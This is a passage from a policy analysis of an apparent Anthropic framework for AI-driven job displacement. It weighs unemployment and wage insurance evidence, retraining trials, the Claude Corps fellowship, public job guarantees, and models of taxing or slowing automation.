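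Anthropic doesn't specify a benefit amount or time limit, so the cost is undetermined. At 10% unemployment, about 17 million people would be out of work. If a quarter of them received $1,000 a month, the payments would cost $51 billion a year. By comparison, all unemployment benefits cost $156 billion in fiscal 2010, not counting administration.

If displacement became still worse, Anthropic's proposal would keep extending benefits but gradually move everyone from payments based on their old wages toward a common floor. With a floor of $400 a week, the bookkeeper who gets $577 would eventually lose $177, and a cook who gets $288 after earning $30,000 a year would gain $112. Anthropic argues that basing benefits on a wage from years ago gets harder to defend on grounds of fairness or cost. It also thinks a common floor would make it easier to move to a broader form of income support later.

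Existing unemployment insurance is less closely linked to pay than it seems. California's maximum benefit was $450 a week in 2019, so under a half-wage formula everyone who had earned more than $46,800 a year got the same amount. California also taxed only the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, so two employers with the same tax rate paid as much for the cook as for the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper could still object that she planned her mortgage around insurance linked to her pay, and that objection has more force in states such as Washington, where the maximum benefit and the taxable wage were both much higher.

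Lasting displacement would also weaken the system's finances. States fund benefits by taxing payrolls, which shrink as people lose their jobs, just when states need the money most. They can borrow from the federal government, but loans make sense only if employment recovers enough for states to repay them.

### How wage insurance works

The US version of wage insurance was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program for people who had lost their jobs because of foreign competition. From 2009 until the program ended in 2022, workers aged 50 or over could receive half of the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. The total each worker could receive was capped at $10,000 for most of those 13 years.

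If a worker's pay fell from $50,000 to $38,000 a year, the program paid half the $12,000 difference, which was $6,000 a year, or $500 a month. Two full years of payments would have totaled $12,000, but the payments reached the cap after 20 months.

| | New wage | Wage insurance | Total | Shortfall from old pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $38,000 | $6,000 | $44,000 | $6,000 |
| Second year | $38,000 | $4,000 | $42,000 | $8,000 |
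| Third year | $38,000 | $0 | $38,000 | $12,000 |

The two-year period started when the person found a job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first. Someone who found the $38,000 job a year after her benefits ended could get only $6,000, so she had a reason to find work quickly. She also had a reason to accept the job, since the payment raised her first-year income from it to $44,000.

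One risk is that people accept poor jobs and get stuck in them. But a long time out of work can lower the wages people are offered, so returning quickly might leave them better off. In theory, either effect could be larger.

### The American evidence

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) links government earnings records to 76,500 displaced workers from about 1,000 firms. It compares people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost them just before 50 and so couldn't get wage insurance. The two groups should otherwise be very similar.

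Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which may draw some people out of work. To correct for this, the researchers looked at workers whose firms had applied for trade assistance and been turned down. None of them could get wage insurance, so any change at 50 had to come from something else. The researchers subtracted this change from the one they found among eligible workers.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments, than those just too young to qualify, who averaged $68,630. Their first spell without work was also about three months shorter. The researchers found no sign that eligible workers settled for lower wages, but also no sign that they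 moved into growing industries or better firms, as some supporters had hoped.

The correction accounts for a good part of the $18,000. The simple comparison at age 50 gives a gain of roughly $10,000, judging by the chart in NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), a summary of the paper. The $18,000 figure is right only if the rejected workers are a good guide to what would have happened to the others. The researchers show that the groups looked similar beforehand, which supports the method but can't prove it valid.

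Hyman and colleagues conclude that the program paid for itself. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. A 20% tax on the extra $18,000 would raise $3,600. Thirteen fewer weeks of unemployment benefits, at the 2019 average of $364 a week, would save up to another $4,700. People who received wage insurance got about $5,600 on average, and many eligible people received none, so the average cost per eligible person was lower.

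Another reason for caution is that wage insurance may look good partly because the alternative delayed some people's return to work. Trade-displaced workers under 50 could get extended unemployment benefits only if they enrolled in training. The researchers' model suggests that this delay wasn't decisive. But *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, found that wage insurance and training might have similar effects in the long run.

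### Why Canada and Germany found less

Canada tested wage insurance in a randomized trial in the mid-1990s. *Testing a Financial Incentive to Promote Re-employment among Displaced Workers* (Bloom, Schwartz and colleagues, 2001) reports that the offer had little effect on job search, employment prospects or unemployment benefits. The offer covered 75% of the gap between old and new pay, up to 250 Canadian dollars a week, which made it more generous than the US program in one respect. But people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks of the offer.

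The trial enrolled 8,144 people and offered the supplement to half of them, according to *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project* (Voyer, 2010). Voyer was president of the organization that ran the trial. Of those offered the supplement, six in ten didn't find a job in time, and only two in ten ever received a payment. The offer raised full-time employment by 4.4 percentage points during the six-month search period. But fifteen months after the start, the group with the offer earned 4.6% less on average, perhaps because a few people had taken worse jobs than they otherwise would have. The trial cost the government $1,340 per person offered the supplement and saved nothing on unemployment benefits.

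Recipients got $8,705 on average, so the program did compensate some people for their losses. In group discussions, participants said the offer led them to consider a wider range of jobs but not to search harder.

Germany introduced wage insurance for people aged 50 and over in 2003. It paid half the fall in take-home pay and topped up pension contributions, for as long as the person would otherwise have received unemployment benefits. *Zielstellung, Förderstrukturen und Effekte der „Entgeltsicherung“* (Brussig, Bernhard and colleagues, 2006) compared unemployed people aged 50 and 51 with those aged 48 and 49, before and after the program began, and found no significant effect on employment.

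Hardly anyone used the German program. About 6,400 people started a subsidized job in 2004, or 1% of new jobs in the age group. Staff at job centers rarely mentioned the money, and some offices turned people down for applying after they had started work. Of 300 users the researchers surveyed, 26% said they would have taken the job anyway and only 8% said they wouldn't have. Most of the rest said the money made the decision easier.

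| | United States | Canada | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could get it | Trade-displaced workers aged 50 or over | Workers displaced after three years or more in a job | Unemployed people aged 50 or over |
| Share of pay gap covered | 50% | 75% | 50%, after tax |
| Deadline for finding a job | None before the two years ran out | 26 weeks | While 180 days of unemployment benefits remained |
| Effect on employment | 8 to 17 points higher for two years | 4.4 points higher in the first six months | None detected |

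The German result is mostly a lesson about administration. A program that so few people use can't do much for the whole age group, even if it works well for those who get it. Hyman and colleagues describe a later experiment in which telling people about the program raised awareness a good deal but participation only slightly, so better publicity may not be enough.

The Canadian result is harder to dismiss. People there understood the offer, and it was assigned at random, which makes the study's design stronger than the American one. With about 4,000 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of around three percentage points, so it is very unlikely to have missed one of 8 to 17 points, although Hyman and colleagues mention the small sample as a limitation.

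The 26-week deadline is a better explanation. The United States had the same deadline in a pilot of its program before 2009, and few people took part. Participation rose markedly after the rules changed. The choice of comparison group probably matters too. Canadians without the offer could look for work while on ordinary benefits, whereas Americans under 50 had to train to extend theirs. Age could also matter, because older workers who have built up high pay with one employer may find it hardest to accept less.

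Anthropic presents this evidence fairly, mentioning the Canadian and German studies and calling them less encouraging. But its claim that savings on benefits and extra tax revenue cover the cost rests on one small program for people around 50, and a young programmer might respond differently. Under the old US rules, a programmer whose salary fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would have received nothing because the new salary was over the limit.

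### When there are few jobs to return to

If 100 people lose their jobs and there are 40 openings at lower pay, unemployment insurance can support all 100 for a time, provided they qualify. Wage insurance may fill the openings sooner, but it can help at most 40 people. Voyer thinks a supplement has little chance of success where there are few jobs, "even low paying jobs".

Hyman and colleagues found that the effect did not differ between places with high and low unemployment, which is encouraging. But fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the program. If an eligible 51-year-old took a job that a 45-year-old would have got, the study's results would include the 51-year-old's gain but not the 45-year-old's loss. If everyone had wage insurance, such losses could cancel much of the gain.

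Employers might also offer lower wages. Under the old program, they didn't know which applicants had wage insurance, and too few had it to matter. If every displaced worker had it, a clinic could offer a bookkeeper $36,000 instead of $38,000, knowing that the government would make up half of the $2,000. Some of the subsidy would then go to the clinic.

Wage insurance therefore suits an economy in which AI moves people into lower-paid work but there are still enough jobs. Unemployment insurance is better suited to a sharp loss of jobs. It can keep people fed and housed while they wait for jobs that may not return. Neither is enough if demand for labor falls permanently. Unemployment insurance would then become a long-term income program that still excludes many of the people who need it.

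### What the research fund could test

Wage insurance is a good subject for the fund because a trial would be fairly cheap. Detecting an effect as small as Canada's 4.4 points takes about 2,000 people in each group, if half would have found work anyway. Most people offered wage insurance never collect it. If 40% of the 2,000 people offered it collected the US average of $5,600, the payments would total about $4.5 million. If half received the full $10,000, the total would be about $10 million, still well within the range of Anthropic's usual grants.

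A useful trial would include people under 50 and higher-paid office workers, and give some participants a 26-week deadline and others none. That could show whether the deadline explains the poor result in Canada. Researchers could also vary by town the share of displaced workers who get the offer, as in the fire drill, to see whether the offer helps some people while harming others.

Triggers are harder to test, since only lawmakers can change them. In its research agenda, Anthropic suggests tying extensions to an industry or occupation. This might extend benefits after a collapse in bookkeeping jobs that barely moved a state's unemployment rate. Researchers could apply such a rule to data from past downturns to see when it would have triggered extensions, how many people it would have reached and how often it would have given a false alarm. They would need good records of people's occupations,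 but the only thing every state records for each worker is quarterly earnings. Tying extensions to occupation also creates a fairness problem. If an accounting firm closed, its bookkeepers might get an extra 20 weeks of benefits while its receptionist got none.

A lottery would be a good way to test payments made after unemployment benefits end. Giving $1,000 a month for a year to 1,000 people who had just run out of benefits would cost $12 million. Researchers could compare their rent arrears, health and job search with those of 1,000 people who were not selected. A third group could receive the same total amount, divided in proportion to their old wages, which would show how much people gain or lose from a flat payment. The fund could also include freelancers and graduates who never qualified for benefits, the groups that existing studies of unemployment insurance cover least.

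## Retraining and paid placements

Wage insurance helps people who can already do the jobs on offer. If the openings are for nurses and the people out of work are bookkeepers, the bookkeepers need training first. Anthropic recommends federal training grants in its framework, but the government's training programs have a poor record. The US Department of Labor has paid for two large national trials since the 1980s, and neither found a lasting rise in earnings from the training itself. Some smaller programs that train people for jobs in one local industry have done much better.

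### Two national trials

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) was the main federal training law of the 1980s and 1990s. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) reports on a trial of its training program that covered 21,000 disadvantaged adults and out-of-school young people at 16 local sites. A lottery decided who could enter the program. Adults who received training did better in some of the first few years, but young people did not. The GAO, Congress's audit office, followed the participants for longer and found no significant effect on earnings or employment after five years (GAO, 1996).

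The program may have spent too little to have much effect. It spent about $3,000 per participant in 1997, so a lasting raise of $3,000 a year would have repaid that amount every year, a return few investments match. Many people in the comparison group also found training elsewhere, which made the program look less useful than it was.

The same problem was worse in the trial of the Workforce Investment Act, the law that replaced JTPA. The research firm Mathematica and its partners picked 28 local areas at random, so that the results would apply to the whole country and not only to places that volunteered. Between November 2011 and April 2013, they assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to one of three groups. The first could use only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-on-one help from a counselor, and the third could also get training paid for by the program.

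*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues, 2015) found that counseling raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person over the follow-up period, or 7–20%, depending on the data source. Adding training to the counseling brought no further gain within 30 months.

But the trial provides little evidence about whether training is worthwhile. The National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for more spending on training, points out that 27% of the people offered funded training earned a vocational credential, compared with 22% of those offered only counseling. If a credential raised someone's pay by $6,000 a year, a five-point difference would raise the group's average by $300 a year, or $750 over 30 months. The two estimates of the gain from counseling are $3,800 apart, so an effect of $750 would be very easy to miss. The trial does show that offering people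 this kind of funding didn't lead many more of them to finish a course.

Anthropic cites the trial to support counseling and job search help for workers in the worst-hit industries, and fairly describes the effect on earnings as modest. The federal programs in the trial served about 7 million job seekers for $1.8 billion, or roughly $260 each, though most of those people got only light help. Counseling would therefore be one of the easier services to expand quickly, provided there were job openings to refer people to.

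*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018), a review that Anthropic also cites, combined more than 200 studies of training, job search help and subsidized work from many countries. On average, the programs had almost no effect on employment at first and a larger one two to three years after people finished. Training in particular took time to raise employment. The programs were also more likely to show a benefit in a recession. One likely reason is that people give up little by training when few employers are hiring, and then finish as jobs return. This timing would help in a temporary AI shock but not if the jobs never came back.

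### Programs that raised earnings

Sectoral programs choose an industry with many local vacancies, ask its employers what they need and train people for those jobs. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomized evaluations of eight such programs, with 6,465 participants in all.

| Evaluation | Jobs people trained for | Gain in earnings, second year | Latest gain |
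|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three programs) | Computer repair, medical offices, construction, manufacturing | 29% | No later follow-up |
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | IT, health care, manufacturing, transportation, environmental cleanup | 14% | At least 12% after six years |
| Project Quest (San Antonio) | Nursing and other health care | Many still in training | Between 12% and 34% after eleven years |
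| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34% after five years |

These gains lasted, unlike those from JTPA. They came mostly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. WorkAdvance, for example, more than doubled the share of people working in the industry they had trained for.

The programs all screened applicants for basic reading and math, and usually for motivation. They taught both a trade and the habits employers expect, then helped people find a job and stayed in touch with them and their employers afterward. They also offered practical support so that people could finish the course.

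Screening can't explain the gains by itself, because everyone in the lottery had already passed it. But screening does limit whom the results apply to. A program that accepted everyone might do worse, even with the same teachers and employers.

Two WorkAdvance providers began by placing people in jobs quickly and later moved to more training first. Katz and colleagues take the change in results as suggestive evidence that placement alone isn't enough. People also finished the courses. At Per Scholas, a New York provider that trains people for IT jobs, 54% of those offered a place in WorkAdvance earned a relevant credential, compared with 8% of the comparison group. That difference, about 45 points, is nine times the difference in the Workforce Investment Act trial. Good and bad training programs may therefore differ in their results partly because some trials' offers changed what people did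 much more than others.

A credential helps because other employers recognize it. Firms are reluctant to pay for training that leads to one, since a rival can then hire the worker away, so government has a reason to pay. A credential can also get employers to consider applicants without degrees whom they would otherwise have ignored.

Length doesn't separate the best programs from the rest. In Milwaukee, an association of employers and unions designed courses of two to eight weeks around requests from particular firms, and these raised second-year earnings by at least 27%. A provider's experience doesn't reliably predict results either. St. Nick's Alliance had ten years of experience with vocational training and achieved little, while two WorkAdvance providers that were essentially starting from scratch raised earnings by at least 12%. Since all the programs combined several services, the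 trials can't show how much each service contributed. Anthropic's research fund could pay for a trial that offers some trainees the full package and others the course without job placement or later support.

### Why the gains may shrink

Most of these programs were small. The trial at each site had between 328 and 698 people, half of them in the comparison group. If a city's hospitals hire 300 medical assistants a year, a program that trains 30 can probably place nearly all of them at the usual wage. If it trains 600, at least half will have to look for work elsewhere, and the hospitals can offer lower wages.

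The participants also differed from the office workers AI may displace. Most had low incomes, no degree and no job when they joined. A 14% gain might raise their pay from $20,000 a year to $22,800. The bookkeeper who lost a $60,000 job and could otherwise get $45,000 would earn $51,300 with the same percentage gain. She would need a gain of about 34%, like Year Up's, to get back to $60,000, and nobody has shown that a course can produce a gain that large for people who already had a well-paid career.

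AI could also change the jobs people are training for. Anthropic wants to fund training for roles with "strong current demand", but those roles may not be in demand in three years. Several of the successful programs trained people for IT support, financial operations and medical office work, much of which is done on a computer. The participants looked for jobs before generative AI existed or was much use, so the best American evidence for retraining comes partly from occupations that AI may now be shrinking.

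Timing matters because training costs money at the start and pays off slowly. Roodman and Massenkoff found that an average course costs $13,000, and a gain of $2,800 a year takes more than four and a half years to cover that. If AI takes over the job after two years, the trainee will have gained only $5,600.

Programs can change what they teach, though. Per Scholas taught computer repair to people who joined around 2004 and broader IT skills to those who joined around 2012. It raised second-year earnings by 35% for the first group and 26% for the second, but it had eight years to adapt. Training for health care looks safer, since much of the work is physical and Project Quest's graduates were still ahead in earnings after eleven years. But it is slow, and Project Quest's courses took one to three years.

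### Job matching and licenses

People who already have the skills for an open job but don't know it exists need no training. Anthropic proposes public investment in AI systems that recommend jobs based on a person's skills, along with digital records that workers can show to employers. It acknowledges that trials of such recommendations in several countries found only modest effects on reemployment. Better matching can fill vacancies sooner but can't create new ones. If a system recommends the same opening to every displaced bookkeeper in a town, most of their applications will fail.

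Other people have the skills for a job but lack the license. Anthropic wants the federal government to reward states that recognize licenses from other states or shorten the process of getting one. It cites evidence that licensing reduces employment and raises prices without enough benefit to justify these harms. About 24% of US workers hold a license or certification, but the reform would affect a smaller share because many certifications are voluntary.

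The proposal is cautious. A nurse could move to a new state more easily but couldn't take on a doctor's work there, because states would keep their rules on what licensed workers may do and who supervises them. Current license holders might still object, because more competition could lower their pay. Licensing reform would be useful whether or not AI displaces many workers, and it costs government little.

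### How Claude Corps works

Anthropic is already paying for one program that combines training with a job. Claude Corps, its $150 million fellowship, will place 1,000 people in at least 400 US nonprofits for a year. Fellows earn $85,000 plus benefits and spend about five hours a week on training. They don't need a degree or programming experience.

Anthropic leads the overall strategy. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science to college students, recruits, trains and employs the fellows. Gamboa (2026) reports in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* that CodePath's chief executive, Michael Ellison, had long wanted to redesign AmeriCorps, the federal service program, for an economy with AI. Social Finance, a nonprofit investment adviser, manages the money, leads the evaluation and is looking for ways to finance a larger program.

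Projects might include building a tool that sorts a legal aid clinic's callers by type of problem, or using Claude to summarize inspection reports for a housing organization. The host organization supervises the fellow and owns whatever the fellow makes.

Each host in the program receives one $10,000 grant, however many fellows it takes, according to Anthropic's *Prospective Hosts*. With 400 hosts, the grants come to $4 million. Press reports disagree about who receives the grant. Cabili (2026), in *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits*, incorrectly writes that each fellow does, which would mean 1,000 grants at a cost of $10 million.

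The whole program costs about $150,000 per fellow. Assuming that benefits and payroll taxes add a quarter to the salary, the money divides roughly like this:

| Item | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|
| Salary | $85,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes (assumed) | $21,250 |
| Share of the grants to 400 hosts | $4,000 |
| Claude licenses and credits, at most | $2,500 |
| Left for recruitment, training, travel, relocation and evaluation | $37,250 |
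| Total | $150,000 |

The same $150,000 would pay for 11 or 12 places on an average training course. That comparison is a little unfair, because most of the money for Claude Corps is pay for a year of work that a nonprofit gets free. But a version for 100,000 people would cost $15 billion a year, so the program seems unlikely to become a general answer to displacement at this price. It is also meant for people like those in the Stanford payroll data, whom firms in exposed occupations seem to be hiring less often, rather than for the 45-year-old bookkeeper.

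Anthropic planned to start with about 100 fellows on 19 October 2026, followed by 300 in March 2027 and 600 in August, according to its *Prospective Fellows* page. The second group was originally due in January. The first fellows were to spend two weeks in online training and then meet in San Francisco in the week of 2 November. By early December, neither Anthropic nor CodePath had confirmed on the program's pages that the training and meeting had taken place, though CodePath was inviting applications for the third group on its *Claude Corps* page.

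### What an evaluation could show

Daniela Amodei said that Anthropic would evaluate Claude Corps after its first year and then decide whether to continue and expand it. The first fellows should finish in October 2027, two months after the last 600 start. Anthropic will therefore commit to all 1,000 placements before it has complete results for the first 100.

The results will also be hard to interpret without a comparison group. CodePath now asks applicants to show something they have built that other people used, such as a website or an app, and to have experience of community or nonprofit work. People who meet these requirements would often find a decent job anyway.

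A lottery would solve the problem. If more people pass the final interview than there are places, CodePath could draw names and follow those who missed out. A lottery could also work for the nonprofits, because Anthropic already plans to make qualified hosts wait for a later group when there are too many. Choosing at random which ones wait would show whether a food bank with two fellows serves more families than one without them. Anthropic promises to measure the hosts' progress and the fellows' careers rigorously, but it doesn't mention a lottery for either.

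### Whether nonprofits will depend on Claude

Every host must be a paying customer of Claude for Nonprofits, Anthropic's discounted service, and fellows learn to build with Claude. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, calls the customer requirement the catch. A nonprofit could finish the year with a tool that its staff use every day and that runs only on Claude. Anthropic leaves maintenance to the host after the year ends, when the free credits will be gone and the fellow may have left.

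The effect could reach well beyond the 400 hosts. StriveTogether, a Cincinnati nonprofit that will host two fellows, hopes they can help standardize the use of AI across its network in 27 states, Gamboa reports. That might save its partners a lot of work, and it would also be a good way for Anthropic to find customers.

The organizers respond that others can copy the program. Social Finance describes it as a blueprint that people can adapt "with other tools, other technologies", according to The NonProfit Times, and CodePath promises in *Introducing Claude Corps* to publish what it learns from each group. Anthropic plans to release some of the underlying technology. These steps would help another funder run a similar program with a different AI model, but they would not help a food bank that wants to stop using Claude.

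Owning the code helps the host more, because it can in principle connect its tool to a different model. Someone would have to rewrite the instructions and check that the new model doesn't make mistakes such as sending urgent callers to the wrong desk, and a small nonprofit may have nobody who can do this. Anthropic could reduce the risk cheaply by having fellows test their tools on a second company's model and leave the host an estimate of the yearly running cost.

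The dependence is real, but for most hosts a year or more of free skilled labor probably outweighs it, and they can turn the offer down. In Gamboa's article, Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, makes a broader objection that would apply even if Claude Corps were a good program. She doubts that any AI company will set aside enough of its profits for everyone affected, and thinks the public should decide what such companies owe.

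### Publicly funded jobs

If private employers don't have enough jobs, government can pay for more. If conditions reached the level of a deep recession, Anthropic proposes that government give larger monthly payments to people who have run out of unemployment benefits if they take work in fields with shortages, including health care, teaching, child and elder care, and public safety. In Tier 3, government would also spend part of the wealth from AI on expanding work in care, education and the community.

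Anthropic's first reason for the expansion is that these fields are already short of staff and people in them may be harder to replace with AI. The second is that the expansion would keep paid work available for those who want it. Anthropic admits that the second reason depends on the value judgment that work gives people something income alone doesn't, but argues that the shortages are reason enough.

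The shortages are a good argument for hiring more teachers and nurses, but a weaker one for hiring people who have lost other jobs. A displaced programmer may be poorly suited to work in a nursery or care home, and would need training and perhaps a license first. Low pay also causes some of these shortages, and raising wages in those cases might attract qualified people who have left the field.

The cost would be large but not impossible. A million jobs at $45,000 a year, plus 25% for benefits and taxes, would cost about $56 billion a year. At 10% unemployment, those jobs would employ one in 17 of the people looking for work.

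A job guarantee is more ambitious because it offers work to everyone who qualifies, while an ordinary public program creates a fixed number of posts and can pick the best applicants. In earlier research, Card, Kluve and Weber found that public employment programs did little to help people into regular jobs afterward, and sometimes set them back. That would be a serious failing in a normal economy, but it would matter less if there were few regular jobs to move into.

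Austria has tested a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, a small town near Vienna that includes the old factory settlement of Marienthal. Starting in October 2020, the public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for more than a year. Participation was voluntary. People first took a preparatory course, then moved into a subsidized job with a private employer or one the program created for them. The jobs paid at least the minimum wage in the relevant collective agreement.

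The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the program in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*. They sorted about 60 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose which of each pair would start in October and which the following February. In February, those already in the program had more income, security, daily structure and social contact than the other group, and felt more valued. Their physical health was no different.

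Kasy and Lehner also compared the town with a weighted mix of similar Austrian towns. Long-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl fell a great deal, partly because anyone who takes a guaranteed job stops being unemployed. They also found no sign that the job guarantee caused other residents to lose work. This second finding is more informative, because ordinary trials of training miss that kind of harm.

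The gains in well-being are relevant to Dario Amodei's worry that money alone won't give people a purpose. In the early 1930s, after Marienthal's textile factory closed, sociologists found that people there had grown apathetic and lost track of time. The new program seems to have reversed some of these effects of unemployment for its participants. But it didn't compare a guaranteed job with an equal amount of cash, so some of the improvement may have come from the money.

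The Austrian experiment also had only 60 participants in one town, so its results may not apply to a country with 17 million people out of work. Austria could find useful jobs for a few dozen people partly because the economy around them was functioning normally. At $56,250 per job, a $30 million grant from the research fund could employ about 530 people for a year. That is enough to repeat the experiment in several American towns, with a second group that receives the same income but no job.

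## Paying or requiring firms to cut jobs more slowly

Most of the programs described so far help people after they have lost a job, but Anthropic also wants to slow the losses. In Tier 1, firms that adopt AI would get a tax credit over several years for moving workers into "substantially different roles" instead of dismissing them. In Tier 2, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives that control how fast firms displace people.

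An accounting firm could claim the credit if its bookkeeper became an adviser to small businesses, but presumably not if she kept doing the same work. Anthropic doesn't suggest an amount for the credit or describe the rules on how quickly firms could cut jobs. Those rules might require longer notice of layoffs, charge firms for each one, or cap the number in a year.

Amodei thinks AI's productivity gains will make the waste from retention incentives worth accepting. If he is right about growth, the country could afford the incentives, but other uses of the money, such as higher unemployment benefits, might still be better. A policy that slows the use of AI also delays some of the gains that would pay for it.

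### Why a firm won't slow down alone

Anthropic wants rules on how quickly firms cut jobs to apply to every firm, so that firms that cut jobs more slowly don't lose business to competitors that lower their costs and then their prices.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives another reason why voluntary restraint fails. In its model, displaced workers are also customers, so every layoff reduces sales across an industry. Suppose ten identical firms employ bookkeepers at $60,000 a year, and software can do each bookkeeper's work for $18,000. A firm that replaces a bookkeeper saves $42,000. She makes up 30% of her lost pay from other sources, so her income falls by $42,000. She would have spent half of that on the ten firms' products. Together the firms lose $21,000 in sales, but her former employer loses only a tenth of that, $2,100.

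The firm therefore replaces her even if its managers know what will happen when everyone does the same. The model also assumes that each further job is harder to automate, so firms stop at some point. The share of jobs they automate is:

- acting separately: (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k
- acting together to maximize their joint profit: (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Here s is the saving per job, ℓ is the industry's lost sales per job, N is the number of firms, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder. With very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero, and the example's figures, which keep the proportions of the economists' own illustration, give twice as much automation as would be best for the firms themselves. An agreement to hold back wouldn't last, since each firm would gain by breaking it whatever the others did. The economists' remedy is a tax equal to the loss a firm imposes on the others, which is $18,900 per job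 with ten firms.

This is a good explanation of why promises wouldn't work, but the numbers shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Few bookkeepers spend half their income at accounting firms, so the model makes more sense for consumer goods as a whole. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that dropping this assumption doesn't remove the problem.

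### How a slower pace could help workers

Anthropic cites two papers in support of retention credits, but both study temporary taxes on automation. Subsidizing a bookkeeper's job can affect a firm's choice in much the same way as taxing the software that could replace the bookkeeper, since the firm compares the two costs. But the tax raises money that the government can give to displaced people, while the credit costs the government money.

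*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models an economy in which a new technology can replace workers in some occupations and gets cheaper over time. Wages in those occupations fall to the cost of the technology. Workers can move to other occupations, where wages rise, but moving takes time. Everyone is better off in the long run, but those still waiting to move are harmed.

Suppose software that could replace a bookkeeper costs $40,000 a year, so her pay falls to $40,000. A 10% tax on the software raises both its cost and her pay to $44,000. Firms stop using the software only where it was barely worth the price, so a small tax costs the economy little, while everyone still working as a bookkeeper earns more.

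Lehr and Restrepo fitted the model to the automation of routine office, sales, factory and transport jobs in the United States after 1985. The affected workers' incomes fell by 12% by 2000 and took until about 2025 to recover. The best policy would have eliminated these losses by taxing the technology at 7.5–10% for the first ten years and then gradually lowering the tax.

The argument for the tax gets weaker as people leave the affected occupations, because the tax then raises the pay of fewer workers. In the model, 2.7% of workers in these occupations switch to others each year and about 2% retire. Of 100 workers, about 63 remain after ten years and 19 after 35. By raising pay, the tax also gives workers less reason to leave, so Lehr and Restrepo would withdraw it faster if workers respond strongly to pay.

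Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too fast even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality. Their argument depends on displaced workers being unable to borrow against future income. A bookkeeper retraining as a nurse will earn more later, but no bank will lend her money on that basis, so a dollar today is worth much more to her than a dollar in ten years. Her employer plans its investment using the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly she needs the money now. If automation came a little later, she would gain more than the firm and its other workers lost.

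In the numerical version of the model, people occasionally get the chance to change occupation. Those who do go through a spell of unemployment and are 18% less productive afterward. They receive unemployment benefits but can't borrow. Beraja and Zorzi matched the model to US wages since 1980. Automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level without a tax, and 22 years with the best tax. That tax starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

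Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while workers in other occupations lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is a modest 0.20%, or $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000, but giving the affected workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 each.

Neither set of tax rates can be applied directly to AI. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing automation when affected workers' wages fell behind faster, which suggests a stronger case for slowing it if AI moves quickly. But automation in their model raises consumption by only 5.3% in 40 years. If AI made the economy grow by 10% a year, as Amodei thinks possible, each year of delay would mean losing far more output.

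### When slowing down stops helping

These models assume that displaced workers have better jobs to move to. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) studies people who are too far into their careers to change occupation, but even in that model the next generation can choose other work. Its proposed tax on robots would end when the current routine workers retire. If AI became a general substitute for labor, neither the bookkeeper nor her children would have better-paid future work to borrow against. Slowing job cuts would still give people more time, as Anthropic says, but it wouldn't lead her to a good job.

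Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, reach a similar conclusion about which technologies to develop. They examine what makes an innovation good for workers, including whether it complements their labor, how much they earn and what share of the product's income goes to labor. Steering innovation toward technologies that are good for workers is more valuable when the safety net works badly. The benefit grows at first as technology makes labor less valuable, but it shrinks past some point, and they conclude that government should then rely more on redistribution.

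In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs and do little to help the drivers, with a device that makes a less skilled worker more valuable by guiding them through a complicated repair. Government could encourage technology like the repair device by funding research and lowering taxes on labor. This might protect more jobs than delaying technology like self-driving vehicles, but officials would have to predict how firms will use a product, and the same AI model can often either assist a bookkeeper or replace her.

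Even when workers have other jobs to move to, slowing automation is a second-best policy. Lehr and Restrepo see no reason to tax the technology if government could identify the people it harms and pay them directly. They also found no benefit from slowing technical progress itself, because that would cost the economy more than a tax would and raise no revenue.

A cap on layoffs has similar drawbacks. Suppose an accounting firm wants to replace four of its ten bookkeepers at once, but the cap lets it lay off only one a year. Together the four work six extra years, and the firm gives up $252,000 in savings, at $42,000 a year for each job. The first to leave gets nothing from the cap, while the last gets three more years of pay. For the same cost, the firm could have replaced all four immediately and given each of them $63,000.

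### Paying for jobs that were safe anyway

Most workers covered by a retention credit would have kept their jobs without it, which raises the cost of each job saved. Suppose the government pays $5,000 for each of 1,000 workers, or $5 million in total. If 900 of them would have kept their jobs anyway and the credit saves the other 100 jobs, each one costs $50,000.

| Would have stayed anyway | Jobs saved | Total cost | Cost per job saved |
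|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | $5 million | $10,000 |
| 900 | 100 | $5 million | $50,000 |
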